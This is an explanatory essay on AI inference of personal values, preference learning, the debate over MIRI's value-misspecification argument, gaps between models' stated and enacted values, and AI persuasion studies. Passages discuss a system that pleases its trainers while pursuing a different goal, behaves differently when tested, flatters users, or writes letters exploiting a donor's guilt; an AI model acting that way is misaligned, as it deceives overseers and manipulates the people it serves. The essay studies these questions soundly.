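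Even when people are honest, they talk about only some parts of their lives. One participant pointed out that somebody who hears mostly about her job will form an impression of her from that. Of the 2,207 topics the system extracted from the chats, 23.4% concerned people in the participants' lives and only 6.3% concerned culture. This may partly explain why Gemini did badly on tradition.

The most instructive failure involved a participant who had never talked about national security. He gave a 5 to the questionnaire's description of someone who thinks it is important that their country is secure and stable. Gemini took his silence on the topic as indifference and gave the description a 2, explaining that it was "not really something I think about".

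Silence is evidence of indifference only if people who care would probably have spoken up. Suppose that half of all users put a high value on national security. Suppose also that 90% of these users would never mention it in a month of chatting with a friendly bot, compared with 97% of everyone else. After a silent month, the probability that a given user cares about it is:

(0.5 × 0.90) ÷ (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.97) = 0.48

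The silence lowers the estimate only from 50% to 48%, but scoring the item 2 out of 6 treats the silence almost as a denial. Gemini had to score every item, so a simple improvement would be to let it leave some blank.

Sometimes a model can correctly infer a value that a person has not discussed. Another participant had not discussed national security either, but he had talked about strategy games, the risks of AI and his plans for law school. Gemini inferred a score of 5 from these remarks, the same score he had given himself. He was struck that it had not chosen 6, because he had also talked about the horrors of war. Gemini gave a third participant a 2 for caring about nature, but he had given himself a 6 and thought the connection with his remarks about meditation was obvious.

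When the chats offer no such clues, a model may fall back on what it takes to be typical. Han and colleagues give some reason to worry about this. They had GPT-4o rate replies while playing people from different groups, and compared the results with questionnaire answers from 37,498 people in the European Social Survey. GPT-4o's male persona scored 0.58 points higher on tradition than its female one, whereas in the survey women scored 0.11 higher. For hedonism, the gap between left-wing and right-wing personas was 0.74 points, compared with 0.03 among real people. Rating replies and answering a questionnaire are different tasks, so the sizes of these gaps are only roughly comparable. Even so, a system with no information except that Mara is a woman and a nurse could easily describe a stereotype.

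The opposite error is to read too much into what a person does mention. One participant rated wanting to be wealthy a 5, but Gemini gave it a 2, citing a cheap but good kebab he had eaten for lunch. Another participant had written that she exists as if she were embarrassed to exist. Gemini treated this embarrassment as a sign that she valued her public image, and rated avoiding shame a 6, extremely important to her, with 95% confidence. She had rated it a 3 and explained that she doesn't really care what others think of her.

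The month studied may also be unusual. Some participants were in the middle of exams or a move abroad, and Yun and colleagues warn against treating a temporary state as a permanent trait. Mara's chats this winter would often mention hospitals and would support high scores for benevolence and family security, but they would reveal very little about whether she loves travel or wants to run her own ward one day.

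### Talked out of one's own answer

The participant who had never mentioned national security then read Gemini's explanation for the low score it had given him. "Wait, this one is really true," he said. "I just don't think about it." He had given the item a 5 himself, but Gemini's fluent argument made him doubt his own rating, even though it was based only on his not having mentioned the subject.

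Yun and colleagues call this automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system over one's own judgement. It usually comes up with things like medical scans or navigation, where the machine may well know better. Here the subject was the man himself. The format probably made resistance harder, since Gemini wrote its explanations in the first person and supported them with things the participant had said. He was reading an argument about himself in something like his own voice. (The persuasive use of such apparent understanding is what the researchers mean by "weaponized empathy".)

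He may have been right to reconsider. He said that his wish to be rich had shown in his chats although he told himself otherwise, and he later conceded that Gemini sometimes captured his real position better than his own answers did. Other participants realised from the explanations that they had misread a question. It is hard for an observer to tell whether a person has learned something true about himself or been talked into something false.

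An experiment could test whether people agree with a system's scores for their values because the scores are accurate or because the explanations are persuasive. Researchers could give some participants a fluent explanation for a score the system had made up, and measure how often they accept it. If people accept made-up scores about as readily as genuine ones, their agreement can't be used to check the system. Repeating the questionnaire a few weeks later would also show whether participants' new view of their values lasted.

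### The questionnaire as a standard

So far the person's own answers have been the standard for judging Gemini. Participants broadly supported that choice. When shown two unlabelled charts of their values, one from the questionnaire and one from Gemini, 15 of the 20 thought the questionnaire's chart represented them better. If they had chosen at random, at least 15 would have picked it about 2% of the time. They chose before reading any of Gemini's explanations, so those could not have influenced them.

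Several of the five who preferred Gemini's chart blamed the questionnaire. One had misread some items about leadership. A Korean participant thought that people from her country tend to choose middle answers. A third said that Gemini did best on the questions where his honest answer was "it depends". The number of messages does not seem to explain the preference, since these five had sent 154 on average and the other fifteen had sent 161.

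Wording can distort an answer as well. A participant asked whether she wanted her country "secure and stable" wondered whether saying yes would make her sound like a Republican. Some people also answer as the person they would like to be. The man who had doubted his own score thought a questionnaire lets you make yourself feel better, whereas a chat goes wrong because it lacks context.

How consistently people answer sets a limit on how well any system can predict them. Cronbach's alpha measures how closely the answers to a value's three items rise and fall together, with 1 as the maximum. For the typical (median) value, alpha was 0.72 for the participants' own answers and 0.78 for Gemini's. Inconsistent answers weaken any correlation between two measures, and the standard formula for the highest correlation one can expect is:

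highest expected correlation = √(alpha of one measure × alpha of the other) = √(0.72 × 0.78) = 0.75

So even if Gemini had identified the underlying value perfectly, its scores would probably have correlated with people's answers at no more than about 0.75. For self-direction of thought, the two alphas were 0.18 and 0.05, which lowers that limit to about 0.09. Because the three items barely measured a common thing in this group, the near-zero kappa for that value is weak evidence of what Gemini could infer.

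Gemini's answers were more consistent than the participants' own for eight of the nineteen values. This does not show that they were accurate, because a model that forms one wrong impression of somebody and applies it to all three items for a value will also be consistent. On wealth, Gemini was less consistent than the participants, with an alpha of −0.12 compared with their 0.60. It treated having money, having the power it brings and showing it off as separate matters, while the participants mostly treated them as one.

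Conduct needs interpreting too, so it isn't necessarily a better standard than what a person says. A participant gave herself a 5 for caring about nature, and Gemini gave her a 2. She thought the low score was fair in a way, because she cares a lot and does little about it. Gemini's score is closer if a value has to show in what a person does, but hers is closer if something can matter to a person and still lose out to work, rent and tiredness. Schwartz's definition allows for the second possibility, since values guide choices in competition with one another.

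It is sensible to combine several imperfect measures, such as a repeated questionnaire, the opinion of close friends, and choices that require the person to give something up. If they agree, one can be fairly confident in the result. But each measure relies on an assumption about how people's words and actions relate to what they want.

### Why Mara stayed

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how much depends on that assumption. Their setting is a branch of machine learning in which a program watches someone act and tries to work out their goals. They divide the explanation of behaviour into two parts. A reward function, *R*, describes what the person wants, and a planner, *p*, describes how the person turns wants into actions. Together they produce the behaviour, π:

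*p*(*R*) = π

An observer sees only π and has to recover both *p* and *R*. If people always chose what served their goals best, the observer would know the planner *p* and could learn a good deal about *R* from their behaviour. But real people get tired, have biases and sometimes act against their own goals, so the planner is unknown, and many different pairs of *p* and *R* produce exactly the same behaviour.

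Mara turned down the promotion. At least three accounts fit:

| What Mara wants | How she chooses | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| Her father to have her help | She does what serves her wants | Stays |
| Her father to go without her help | She does the opposite of what serves her wants | Stays |
| Nothing in particular | She acts from habit, whatever she wants | Stays |

The second row is absurd, but watching her for longer won't rule it out. A woman who wants to neglect her father and always acts against her wants would also visit him every evening. Asking her doesn't help either, because speaking is also behaviour, and such a woman would say that she loves him.

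The trick is general. For any planner *p*, define a reversed planner, −*p*, that treats every want as if it were its opposite, so that (−*p*)(*R*) = *p*(−*R*). Now give the reversed planner the reversed wants:

(−*p*)(−*R*) = *p*(*R*) = π

The two reversals cancel, and the behaviour is the same in every situation.

This problem is more serious than the uncertainty over whether Mara acted from benevolence or conformity. If we assume she is reasonably sensible, those two values lead to different choices in other situations, so more evidence would help. But reversing both her wants and her planner leaves every prediction unchanged, so no amount of evidence can show which description is correct.

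Occam's razor, the rule that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits, gives little reason to prefer the original account to the reversed one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that can generate the explanation, and the two minus signs in the reversed account add almost nothing to that length.

Another strange account does even better under the simplicity rule. In this account, Mara is perfectly rational and at every moment wants to do exactly what she does. Writing it down takes only a description of her behaviour and a few extra lines. Any account that produces her behaviour must contain at least as much information as the behaviour itself, so no rival can be much shorter. Most people would believe an account that includes her love for her father, her ambition, her tiredness and her habit of putting things off. That account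 must also specify where her wants end and her failings begin, so it is probably longer. The simplicity rule therefore gives no reason to choose it, and may even count against it.

They conclude that an observer has to make assumptions about which behaviour reflects what a person wants and which is a mistake. They call these assumptions normative, and nobody can derive them from the behaviour alone.

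People can understand one another because they share many such assumptions, for instance that people mostly pursue what they want, that they usually mean what they say to friends, that regret suggests a mistake and that hardly anyone wishes a sick parent ill. A language model learns from text in which people constantly explain each other in these terms, so it has good grounds for ranking the first row of the table above the second. In ordinary life this is enough to set aside the wilder possibilities. The main point of the argument still holds, though, because the assumptions come from knowledge of people in general and are not in the record of what Mara did.

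Shared assumptions also help less as the rival explanations become more believable. Perhaps Mara stayed because she wants to look after her father, or perhaps she wanted to go but gave in to guilt against her own better judgement. Plenty of sensible people would choose each explanation, and they would disagree about which of her motives is what she wants and which is a failing. She might welcome a letter about devotion to family if the first explanation is right, but if the second is right, the letter would play on the guilt that kept her from leaving.

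A good friend might ask Mara whether she would still have stayed if nobody could have blamed her for leaving. The charity's system has only one sentence from her, and Mara may not be sure of the answer herself.

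## Recognising a value, understanding it and sharing it

A friend who asked Mara why she stayed would probably care about the answer, while a fundraiser might ask only because the answer is useful. Both could reach the same correct account of what matters to her, so having a correct account is no sign of sharing her concern.

An AI system can do three things with a value, and people often run them together. Naming a value means giving it the right label, as when a model reads Mara's remark and answers "benevolence". Understanding it means being able to apply it to new cases, weigh it against other values and explain why it matters. A system that understood Mara's concern for her father could work out that she might take the promotion if her brother moved back home, but probably wouldn't take it just for a higher salary. Being guided by a value means that the value affects what the system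 itself does, even when something else pulls the other way. If concern for Mara guided the charity's system, it would stop asking her for monthly payments on learning that she was behind with her rent. (None of this requires the system to feel anything.)

Con artists can recognise and understand a value very well without sharing it. In one common fraud, a caller tells an elderly woman that her grandson is in jail and needs bail money tonight. The caller has to know that she loves her grandson, that she will pay to protect him, and that she will keep quiet if she thinks he is ashamed. The caller may predict her behaviour better than her neighbours could, but her love for her grandson matters to him only as a way to get the money.

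The reverse is also common. Many kind people have never heard of Schwartz's list and would struggle to name the value they act on.

Language models can clearly explain values as well as name them. People who checked the values GPT-4 had listed for everyday situations approved most of its explanations. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, have long disagreed about whether understanding values makes a system more likely to act on them.

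### The genie that knows

Much of the older argument comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, went back over their writings to ask how well they had aged. The argument has roughly five steps:

1. Human values are complex. In an essay by Yudkowsky, someone wishes for their mother to be far from the middle of a burning building. A genie could grant this by throwing her out, because the wish leaves out her life and health.
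2. A powerful system pursues the goal its designers actually gave it, whatever they meant.
3. Pursuing an incomplete goal hard enough leads to disaster. MIRI's 2017 research agenda imagines a system that sets out to cure cancer and kidnaps people as test subjects.
4. Such a system would learn what people really value, but learning this would not change its goal.
5. Designers therefore have to give the system the right goal, and cannot count on its intelligence to correct a wrong one.

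The fourth step is that a system can understand a value without being guided by it. MIRI's agenda supports this with a comparison to evolution. Natural selection made sex pleasant because sex led to children, yet people who learn this do not give up contraception. Bensinger's essay "The genie knows, but doesn't care" similarly argues that if programmers give a system a flawed goal, the flaw will keep shaping its actions long after it fully understands human values. Telling the system to become good once it is clever enough doesn't help, because the programmers would first have to express "good" in code.

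An obvious way round this is to have the system learn its goal from people, much as image classifiers learn to recognise cats without anyone writing a rule. Soares discussed this approach in "The Value Learning Problem" (2016), but warned that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task".

### What GPT-4 changed

Barnett accepts that a system could know human values without pursuing them. He does not claim that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model when he wrote, cares about anyone, or that MIRI expected AI systems to misunderstand people. His argument is narrower:

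1. MIRI's writers thought two tasks were hard. One was to specify an explicit function that judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person does. The other was to get an AI system to care about that function.
2. GPT-4 can tell good outcomes from bad ones nearly as well as an ordinary person, and it gives its verdict when someone asks.
3. Developers could soon use the answers of such a model as the function.
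4. The first task is therefore easier than MIRI suggested, and MIRI should think alignment as a whole somewhat easier too.

The second premise depends on GPT-4 giving its verdicts openly. A system that merely understood human values might lie about them or say nothing, which would be useless to a developer who needed to know whether an outcome was good.

For the first premise, Barnett cites a 2017 talk in which Soares discussed the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called the scene fairly realistic for a fictional depiction of AI, and said the first difficulty was that Mickey's instruction left out other things he cared about. The broom does exactly what it was told, so the failure is in how Mickey specified the goal.

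Yudkowsky replied that since 1996 he had never thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. He thought the complexity of human values mattered because designers have to get those values into a system's preferences, and a complex target is easier to miss than a simple one. GPT-4's good answers show progress in prediction, which he had always considered the easier part. He compared this progress to making smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. The machine might need bearings, but smoother ones are no reason to expect it to work.

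Barnett answered that Yudkowsky had rebutted a claim he never made. Another participant, trying to find what was still in dispute, argued that if a developer can write "ask GPT what is good", a complex target now has a very short description, so perhaps it is no longer so easy to miss. A critic objected that "phone a stranger and ask what is good" is just as short, and nobody thinks it solves alignment. Defenders of the idea replied that a stranger would know too little about each decision and answer too slowly, while a language model built into the system would have neither problem. This is a fair answer about the quality and speed of the advice, but the system could still ignore it.

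MIRI's defenders also argue that training corrects beliefs more reliably than goals. Training will correct a system's false beliefs about chemistry because they lead to bad predictions, but a system can be excellent at chemistry without caring about people. Critics replied that developers can penalise bad behaviour just as they penalise bad predictions. This works for behaviour developers can see, but a system that had a different goal, and had worked out that pleasing its trainers was the best way to achieve it, would earn the same scores as one that aimed to behave well. Much of the remaining disagreement is about how likely training is to produce such a system.

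Early understanding of human values may make good goals more likely. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* accepts that a system can know what honesty means without being motivated by it, but argues that training is more likely to build a model's motives around such concepts because present models learn them very early. Natural selection could not aim people directly at genetic fitness in this way, because people learned about natural selection long after it had shaped what they want. This difference weakens MIRI's comparison with contraception.

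Barnett seems right about the first task. Bensinger has acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky did not expect AI to handle language this well so early. Barnett later restated his point more simply, saying that the old thought experiments imagined systems that followed flawed instructions literally, whereas language models usually do what the user meant. Yudkowsky seems right that this leaves the second task open. A charity's system can probably now tell a kind letter from one that exploits Mara's guilt, which would have been very hard to program by hand, but it might still send the exploitative one.

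### Whether a moral judgement has to motivate

Moral philosophers have long disagreed about whether someone can sincerely judge an action right and have no motivation to do it. Internalists say this is impossible. If a man says he ought to visit his dying father but has no inclination to go, they doubt that he means it, though many make an exception for people who are depressed or otherwise not thinking rationally. Externalists hold that the judgement and the motivation are separate, and usually occur together because most people want to do what is right.

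The test case is the amoralist, who knows what is right but doesn't care. The externalist David Brink argued that such a person is possible. Internalists often reply with R. M. Hare's observation that people sometimes use moral words as if in inverted commas. On this view, when the amoralist calls theft "wrong", he means only that other people call it wrong.

Suppose a language model says it would be wrong to frighten Mara into giving, and then writes her a frightening letter. An externalist can say that the model made a moral judgement that did not affect its conduct. An internalist will say that it never made the judgement and only reported what people would call wrong. Mara gets the same letter either way, and the internalist has to see how the model acts before deciding whether it was sincere. Internalism therefore gives little reason to hope that a system that talks well about ethics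 will act well.

Internalism also doesn't apply to naming what Mara values. "Mara cares about her father" is a claim about Mara, and a person can believe it without making a moral judgement. Similarly, a historian can describe a duelling code in detail without wanting to duel.

### Judging an emotion without feeling it

Curry and Cercas Curry (2022) argue in *Computer says "No"* that a chatbot's lack of emotion limits what it can judge. By their definition, empathy requires identifying someone's emotion and sharing it, and they hold that no AI system can do either. They argue that because a chatbot cannot understand an emotion, it cannot accurately judge whether the emotion is reasonable. They conclude that it should not calm some feelings and encourage others, especially as nobody can predict the results or hold the chatbot responsible for them. They allow that therapy and teaching may be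 exceptions.

The worry that chatbots might calm people down is serious. If a manager passes over the best candidate because of her gender, a colleague's anger may prompt a written complaint. A chatbot that soothed that anger simply because anger is unpleasant would also remove a good motive for complaining.

But the standards they propose for judging emotions give the best reply to their claim that a chatbot can't apply them. They list four ways in which an emotion can go wrong:

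- It may not fit its object, like fear where there is no danger.
- It may rest on bad reasons. Tsunamis are dangerous, but someone who fears them because they supposedly cause genetic mutations is afraid for a bad reason.
- It may be imprudent, like showing anger to someone holding a gun.
- It may be morally objectionable, like taking pleasure in another person's pain.

Suppose Mara tells the chatbot that she feels guilty for having wanted the promotion. The guilt fits only if she did something wrong. Whether she has good reasons for it depends on what she believes and why, and whether it is prudent depends on how it affects her. A system could assess much of this from facts about her situation without having felt guilt itself, just as people can recognise that a phobia they have never had is unreasonable. The fourth standard, whether the guilt is morally right, requires a moral view, which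 is not a feeling either.

Curry and Cercas Curry observe that people learn to identify emotions partly through their own. This describes how humans acquire the skill, but doesn't show that there is no other way. They also mention "rational compassion", a more distanced concern for others that the psychologist Paul Bloom recommends in place of empathy, but leave open whether an AI system could manage it.

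This reply does not answer their other objections. A friend would know whether Mara blames herself for everything and would consider that before deciding what to say, but a chatbot that has seen one remark cannot. It is also unclear who should be held responsible if the chatbot talks her out of a justified feeling. Both problems would remain even if the chatbot had emotions of its own.

### Values stated and values acted on

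If understanding a value doesn't guarantee being guided by it, models' behaviour should sometimes show the gap. In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026) looked for this gap in advice, using 4,941 situations they had collected in which someone asks for guidance. For each situation, a model first indicated whether its advice should encourage each of Schwartz's ten values, discourage it or stay neutral. Separately, the model wrote the advice, either directly or after a four-step chain of reasoning. Two other OpenAI models then identified the values in the advice.

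The score is an F1 averaged over the three possible answers (encourage, neutral, discourage), so that 1 would mean the advice always matched the stated values. These are the results on a common set of 500 situations:

| Model | Advice written directly | Advice after reasoning | Random answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.453 | 0.415 | 0.303 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.477 | 0.498 | 0.307 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.477 | 0.432 | 0.284 |
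| Qwen3-8B | 0.442 | 0.399 | 0.302 |

When the models reasoned before responding, the match between values and conduct became slightly worse in three of the four. Rakshit and colleagues call this "pseudo-deliberation", the appearance of principled reasoning without matching conduct. The exception, Gemini 3 Flash, is the newest of the four, so the effect may not hold for current systems.

The scores also make the gap look wider than it is. Suppose a model's stated position is to encourage benevolence in 95% of situations, and its replies encourage it in 90%, with no connection between the two. The stated position and the reply would match 86% of the time. But the model would score 0.92 for "encourage", 0.07 for "neutral" and 0 for "discourage", which it never used. The average is 0.33, barely above chance. Something like this may explain why GPT-4o scored near chance on benevolence, a value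 it often endorsed.

Rakshit and colleagues also measured the average distance between stated and expressed values, which is easier to interpret. For GPT-4o on the full collection, this distance implies that at least 66% of individual labels matched when the model answered directly, and at least 64% when it reasoned first. Some of the mismatches are probably harmless, because a short reply can't promote every value a model has endorsed in principle.

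GPT-4o often mentioned achievement, power and stimulation in its reasoning and then left them out of its advice. It kept security and universalism more often. Rakshit and colleagues suggest that training towards socially acceptable answers may be the cause. If Mara had asked such a model about the promotion, it might have recognised in its reasoning how much her career meant to her and then written only about her father.

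Correcting the final text worked better than correcting the reasoning. Two rounds of rewriting raised GPT-4o's score from 0.451 to 0.577, while two rounds of repairing its reasoning raised it only from 0.432 to 0.444. The same kind of value detector guided the rewriting and scored the result, which favours rewriting. But in blind comparisons, people also preferred the rewritten replies about two thirds of the time, excluding ties.

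### When the user pulls the other way

A value that guides someone should also hold up under pressure. In *Model vs. User*, Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026) staged ten-turn conversations between an assistant and a second model that played the user. They steered the assistant towards one value, such as self-direction, while the simulated user pushed for its opposite, such as security. Some of the steering used written instructions, and the rest altered the assistant's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text. The researchers tracked which value was stronger with a probe, a simple classifier trained to identify values from those activations.

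Without steering, the three assistants tended to favour self-direction over security and universalism over power. When the assistant and user pushed in opposite directions, the value the assistant initially favoured prevailed in 39 of 48 cases. Which side pushed for that value made little difference.

The effect of written instructions also tended to fade. When Qwen3-14B was instructed to favour self-direction while the user argued for security, self-direction began with a lead of 2.10 on the probe's scale. By the second turn the lead had shrunk to between 0.1 and 0.4, where it stayed. Altering the activations often had a longer-lasting effect but sometimes made the text much less coherent. In the worst case, the assistant repeated itself and scored 21.5 out of 100 for coherence.

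A charity that instructs a model to put supporters' welfare first therefore learns little from a good first reply. The experiment differed from a charity's real use of a model, though, because it tested three open-weight models with no human users. Nobody checked the probe's scores against human judgement. The scores were based on the whole conversation up to the end of each reply, so the user's words may have influenced the assistant's scores.

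### Agreement and resistance in real conversations

*Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025), a study by Anthropic of its own chatbot, Claude, used conversations with real users. The researchers sampled 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 that needed more than a factual answer. A Claude model then classified how the chatbot had responded to the values users expressed.

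The classifier found no values to respond to in about 36% of these conversations. In the rest, Claude supported users' values about 66% of the time, acknowledged them neutrally 15% of the time, reframed them 10% of the time and resisted them 8% of the time. Reframing was especially common in conversations about mental health and relationships. Strong resistance was typical when users valued things like "rule-breaking" and wanted harmful content.

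Huang and colleagues also counted mirroring, where the user and Claude expressed the same value, such as authenticity. This happened in 20.1% of supportive exchanges but only 1.2% of those with strong resistance. A system would mirror a user's values if it shared them, but also if it had learned to flatter, and Huang and colleagues say that further research would have to separate the two.

The resistance is better evidence, because if Claude simply reflected whatever its users valued, it would have gone along with the rule-breakers as well. But its refusals could come from a general concern about harm or from a narrower habit of turning down certain kinds of request, and these would lead to different responses only in cases unlike those Claude met in training. Claude also extracted the values from its own responses, though human reviewers agreed with it in 98.8% of the cases they checked.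 Huang and colleagues define a value by its apparent influence on a response and make no claim about what causes that influence.

### Testing what guides a system

Testing whether concern for Mara guides the charity's system requires a case where that concern conflicts with raising donations. A tester could give the system two descriptions of Mara that differ only in whether she is behind with her rent. If the system asks for the same monthly sum in both cases, concern for her welfare is not guiding the request, however warm the letter sounds.

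If the system asks the poorer Mara for less, one explanation is concern for her. Another is that it predicts she would cancel a larger donation after a month, and asking for less is a way to keep her as a donor. The tester could specify that the payments are certain to continue and see whether the system still asks for less. Each variation can rule out a rival explanation. A system that can tell when it is being tested may behave differently elsewhere, and, as Armstrong and Mindermann showed, behaviour alone cannot narrow the explanations down to one. But consistent results over many such cases would justify some confidence about similar cases in future.

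Experiments on a system's internals could add to this. If weakening the activations associated with a person's welfare made the system ask the poorer Mara for more, those activations had probably helped to limit what it asked her for. The tester would also have to check that the change hadn't simply damaged the system, as steering damaged some of the assistants in Liscio and colleagues' work.

Mara can't do any of this. She gets one letter, and a system guided only by donations could have written exactly the same words as a system guided by concern for her.

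## Whether AI can make compelling emotional appeals

Researchers measure how compelling a message is in three ways. Some ask readers to rate how moving or persuasive they found it. Others check whether readers' attitudes change, usually by asking how much they agree with a statement before and after reading. The most demanding measure is whether readers act, for example by giving money. Mara might call the hospice's letter beautiful without thinking better of the hospice, or come to admire the hospice but never set up a monthly payment.

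Experiments also show that ratings of persuasiveness can differ from changes in attitude. In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), 24 people each held four conversations with a chatbot that argued against their opinions. In half of the conversations, the chatbot also received the person's heart rate and pupil size from a headset, with instructions to infer their state and adapt to it. Before participants knew about this, they rated the chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale when it had the signals. Once they knew, the advantage shrank to 0.33 points, but there was no clear sign that the signals had become less effective at shifting opinions. One participant thought the chatbot's points were "quite valid" but did not change their mind. The study is small, and participants always learned about the sensing halfway through, so the drop in ratings may have had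 another cause.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) compared attitudes with actions on a much larger scale. In two experiments with 14,779 adults in the UK, participants chatted with a model about either one of eight real petitions or a neutral topic. To sign a petition, participants had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. The persuasive chats raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

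The versions of the chatbot that changed attitudes the most were not the ones that collected the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight in the second. Both experiments tested few versions, so they could easily have missed a moderate link. With eight versions, a correlation has to reach about 0.7 to be statistically significant. The best evidence of a real difference is that, of those eight, the version that concentrated on facts about the issue changed attitudes the most and increased signatures the least.

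### Predicting what someone will feel

Arousing an emotion on purpose requires some ability to predict what the reader will feel. Psychologists measure this ability with emotional-intelligence tests, which typically describe a short situation and offer several answers. For example, test-takers might read that a nurse hears a colleague has taken the job she turned down, then choose whether she is most likely to feel envy, pride, disgust or fear. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave five such tests to six models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The models averaged 81% correct, compared with 56% for the people in the tests' original studies. Newer models probably do at least as well.

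These scores suggest that models can identify which emotions usually go with which situations. But a test item includes the facts needed to answer it, while Mara's one sentence leaves most of them out. The official answer is also what a typical person would feel, but Mara might be relieved that somebody else has the job. Picking "envy" from a list is also much easier than writing a page that makes someone envious.

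A reply can also look well adapted to an emotion that the person may not feel. While preparing their experiment, Wei and colleagues asked four researchers to look for emotional adaptation in the chatbot's replies. The researchers found it in 251 of 252 judgements when the model had the bodily signals and an instruction to use them, compared with 38 of 252 when it had only the instruction. The signals clearly affected the replies. But a racing heart can mean fear, anger or excitement, and this comparison did not test whether the model had identified the right emotion.

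### How models write when asked for emotion

*Mind What You Ask For* (Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2025) studied how asking a model for emotional arguments changes its wording. It compared arguments by twelve models on topics such as the death penalty, abortion and climate change. Some prompts asked for emotional arguments, some for rational ones, and a plain prompt asked only for arguments that would change someone's mind. A word-counting program calculated what percentage of the words in each text belonged to categories such as sadness or certainty.

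Emotional prompts produced more emotional words. Claude 3.5 Sonnet used the most, at 11.0% of its words, or about 22 in a 200-word letter. Words expressing anxiety and sadness also became more common, although the highest rate for anxiety was only about one word in 200. In most models, the tone was more positive than negative.

Anger was an exception, in that the models used more angry words in rational arguments than in emotional ones, and most models used the most angry words with the plain prompt. The topics may explain this, because it is hard to argue about the death penalty without mentioning crime or injustice. A model can therefore use angry words even when nobody has asked for emotion.

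The emotional arguments also contained more words associated with thinking, such as those expressing insight or certainty. Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues take this as a sign of greater cognitive complexity, but a word count is weak evidence for that. For example, "Think how you would feel if you knew" contains several such words but no reasoning. The emotional and rational prompts also described the reader's gender and personality, while the plain prompt did not, so differences in wording from the plain prompt's arguments may be partly due to those descriptions.

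Four researchers looked for familiar techniques of influence in 517 of the emotional and rational arguments that the models wrote. They found appeals to what other people do or think in 59% of them and appeals to authority in 45.6%, while only 8.3% suggested that time or supply was running out. The researchers did not ask readers whether the arguments moved them.

More forceful wording does not always have more effect. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had 320 people make a series of predictions, such as whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a prediction by GPT-4o, and some also read an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

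People followed the AI more often when it came with a neutral explanation than when it came with none. Extremely persuasive explanations, which used exaggerated language, seemed to have a smaller effect, and people took longer to decide after reading them. None of the explanations made decisions more accurate, apparently because people also followed the AI more often when it was wrong. The explanations were ordinary prose about things like study time and absences, not stories meant to arouse emotion. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that a charity should ask a model for the most dramatic letter it can write.

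### Stories and moral appeals against facts

Storytelling and appeals to moral values are the usual alternatives to arguing with facts. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, compared them in three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK, using 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation. The researchers randomly gave the model one of eight instructions:

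- **Plain:** be as persuasive as possible.
- **Information:** present many facts and much evidence.
- **Storytelling:** share personal experiences and build a compelling narrative.
- **Moral reframing:** connect the position to the person's own core moral values.
- **Deep canvassing:** draw out the person's views and listen before arguing.
- **Norms:** show that other people, especially similar ones, agree.
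- **Debate:** use rhetorical methods found in debates in the UK Parliament.
- **Combined:** choose freely among all these strategies.

The plain instruction moved attitudes by 8.34 points, and the information instruction moved them by 10.60. No other strategy, including storytelling, beat the plain instruction by more than 1.37 points. Moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse than the plain instruction.

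Strategies that led models to make more checkable claims generally persuaded people more. The correlation was 0.76, but its strength is very uncertain (95% interval 0.05 to 0.99). Moral reframing may have done badly because it left less room for facts. It also required the model to work out someone's values during a short chat, so some arguments may have appealed to values the person didn't hold. Its poor result therefore doesn't mean that people are indifferent to their own values.

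The researchers also tested personalisation by giving some models information about the person. The simplest version used the person's initial rating and written reasons for it, and later versions added details such as age, education and political party. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average, and no method in any of the experiments added more than one point. None of the methods gave the model a profile of the person's values, so these results are at most indirect evidence about appeals fitted to someone's values.

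Conversation made a larger difference. Talking with GPT-4o changed attitudes 41% more than reading a 200-word message it had written, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. These figures imply that the written messages moved attitudes by about seven points. A letter to Mara could therefore be fairly persuasive, but probably less so than a chat about the same subject.

The information instruction also made some models less accurate. Under this instruction, 62% of claims by a March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under the others. Accuracy matters for emotional appeals too, because if the model invents a family that the hospice turned away, Mara's compassion for them is misplaced.

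### AI against expert persuaders

These results don't show whether a skilled human persuader would do better than a model. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, using four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion. The first three experiments measured attitudes to ten UK policy proposals. Participants held a typed conversation, typically lasting about 14 minutes, without being told whether their partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

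The human persuaders included professional canvassers and competitive debaters. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the ten issues, were paid to prepare for about eight hours, and competed for a top prize of £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Their effect on attitudes (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
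| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

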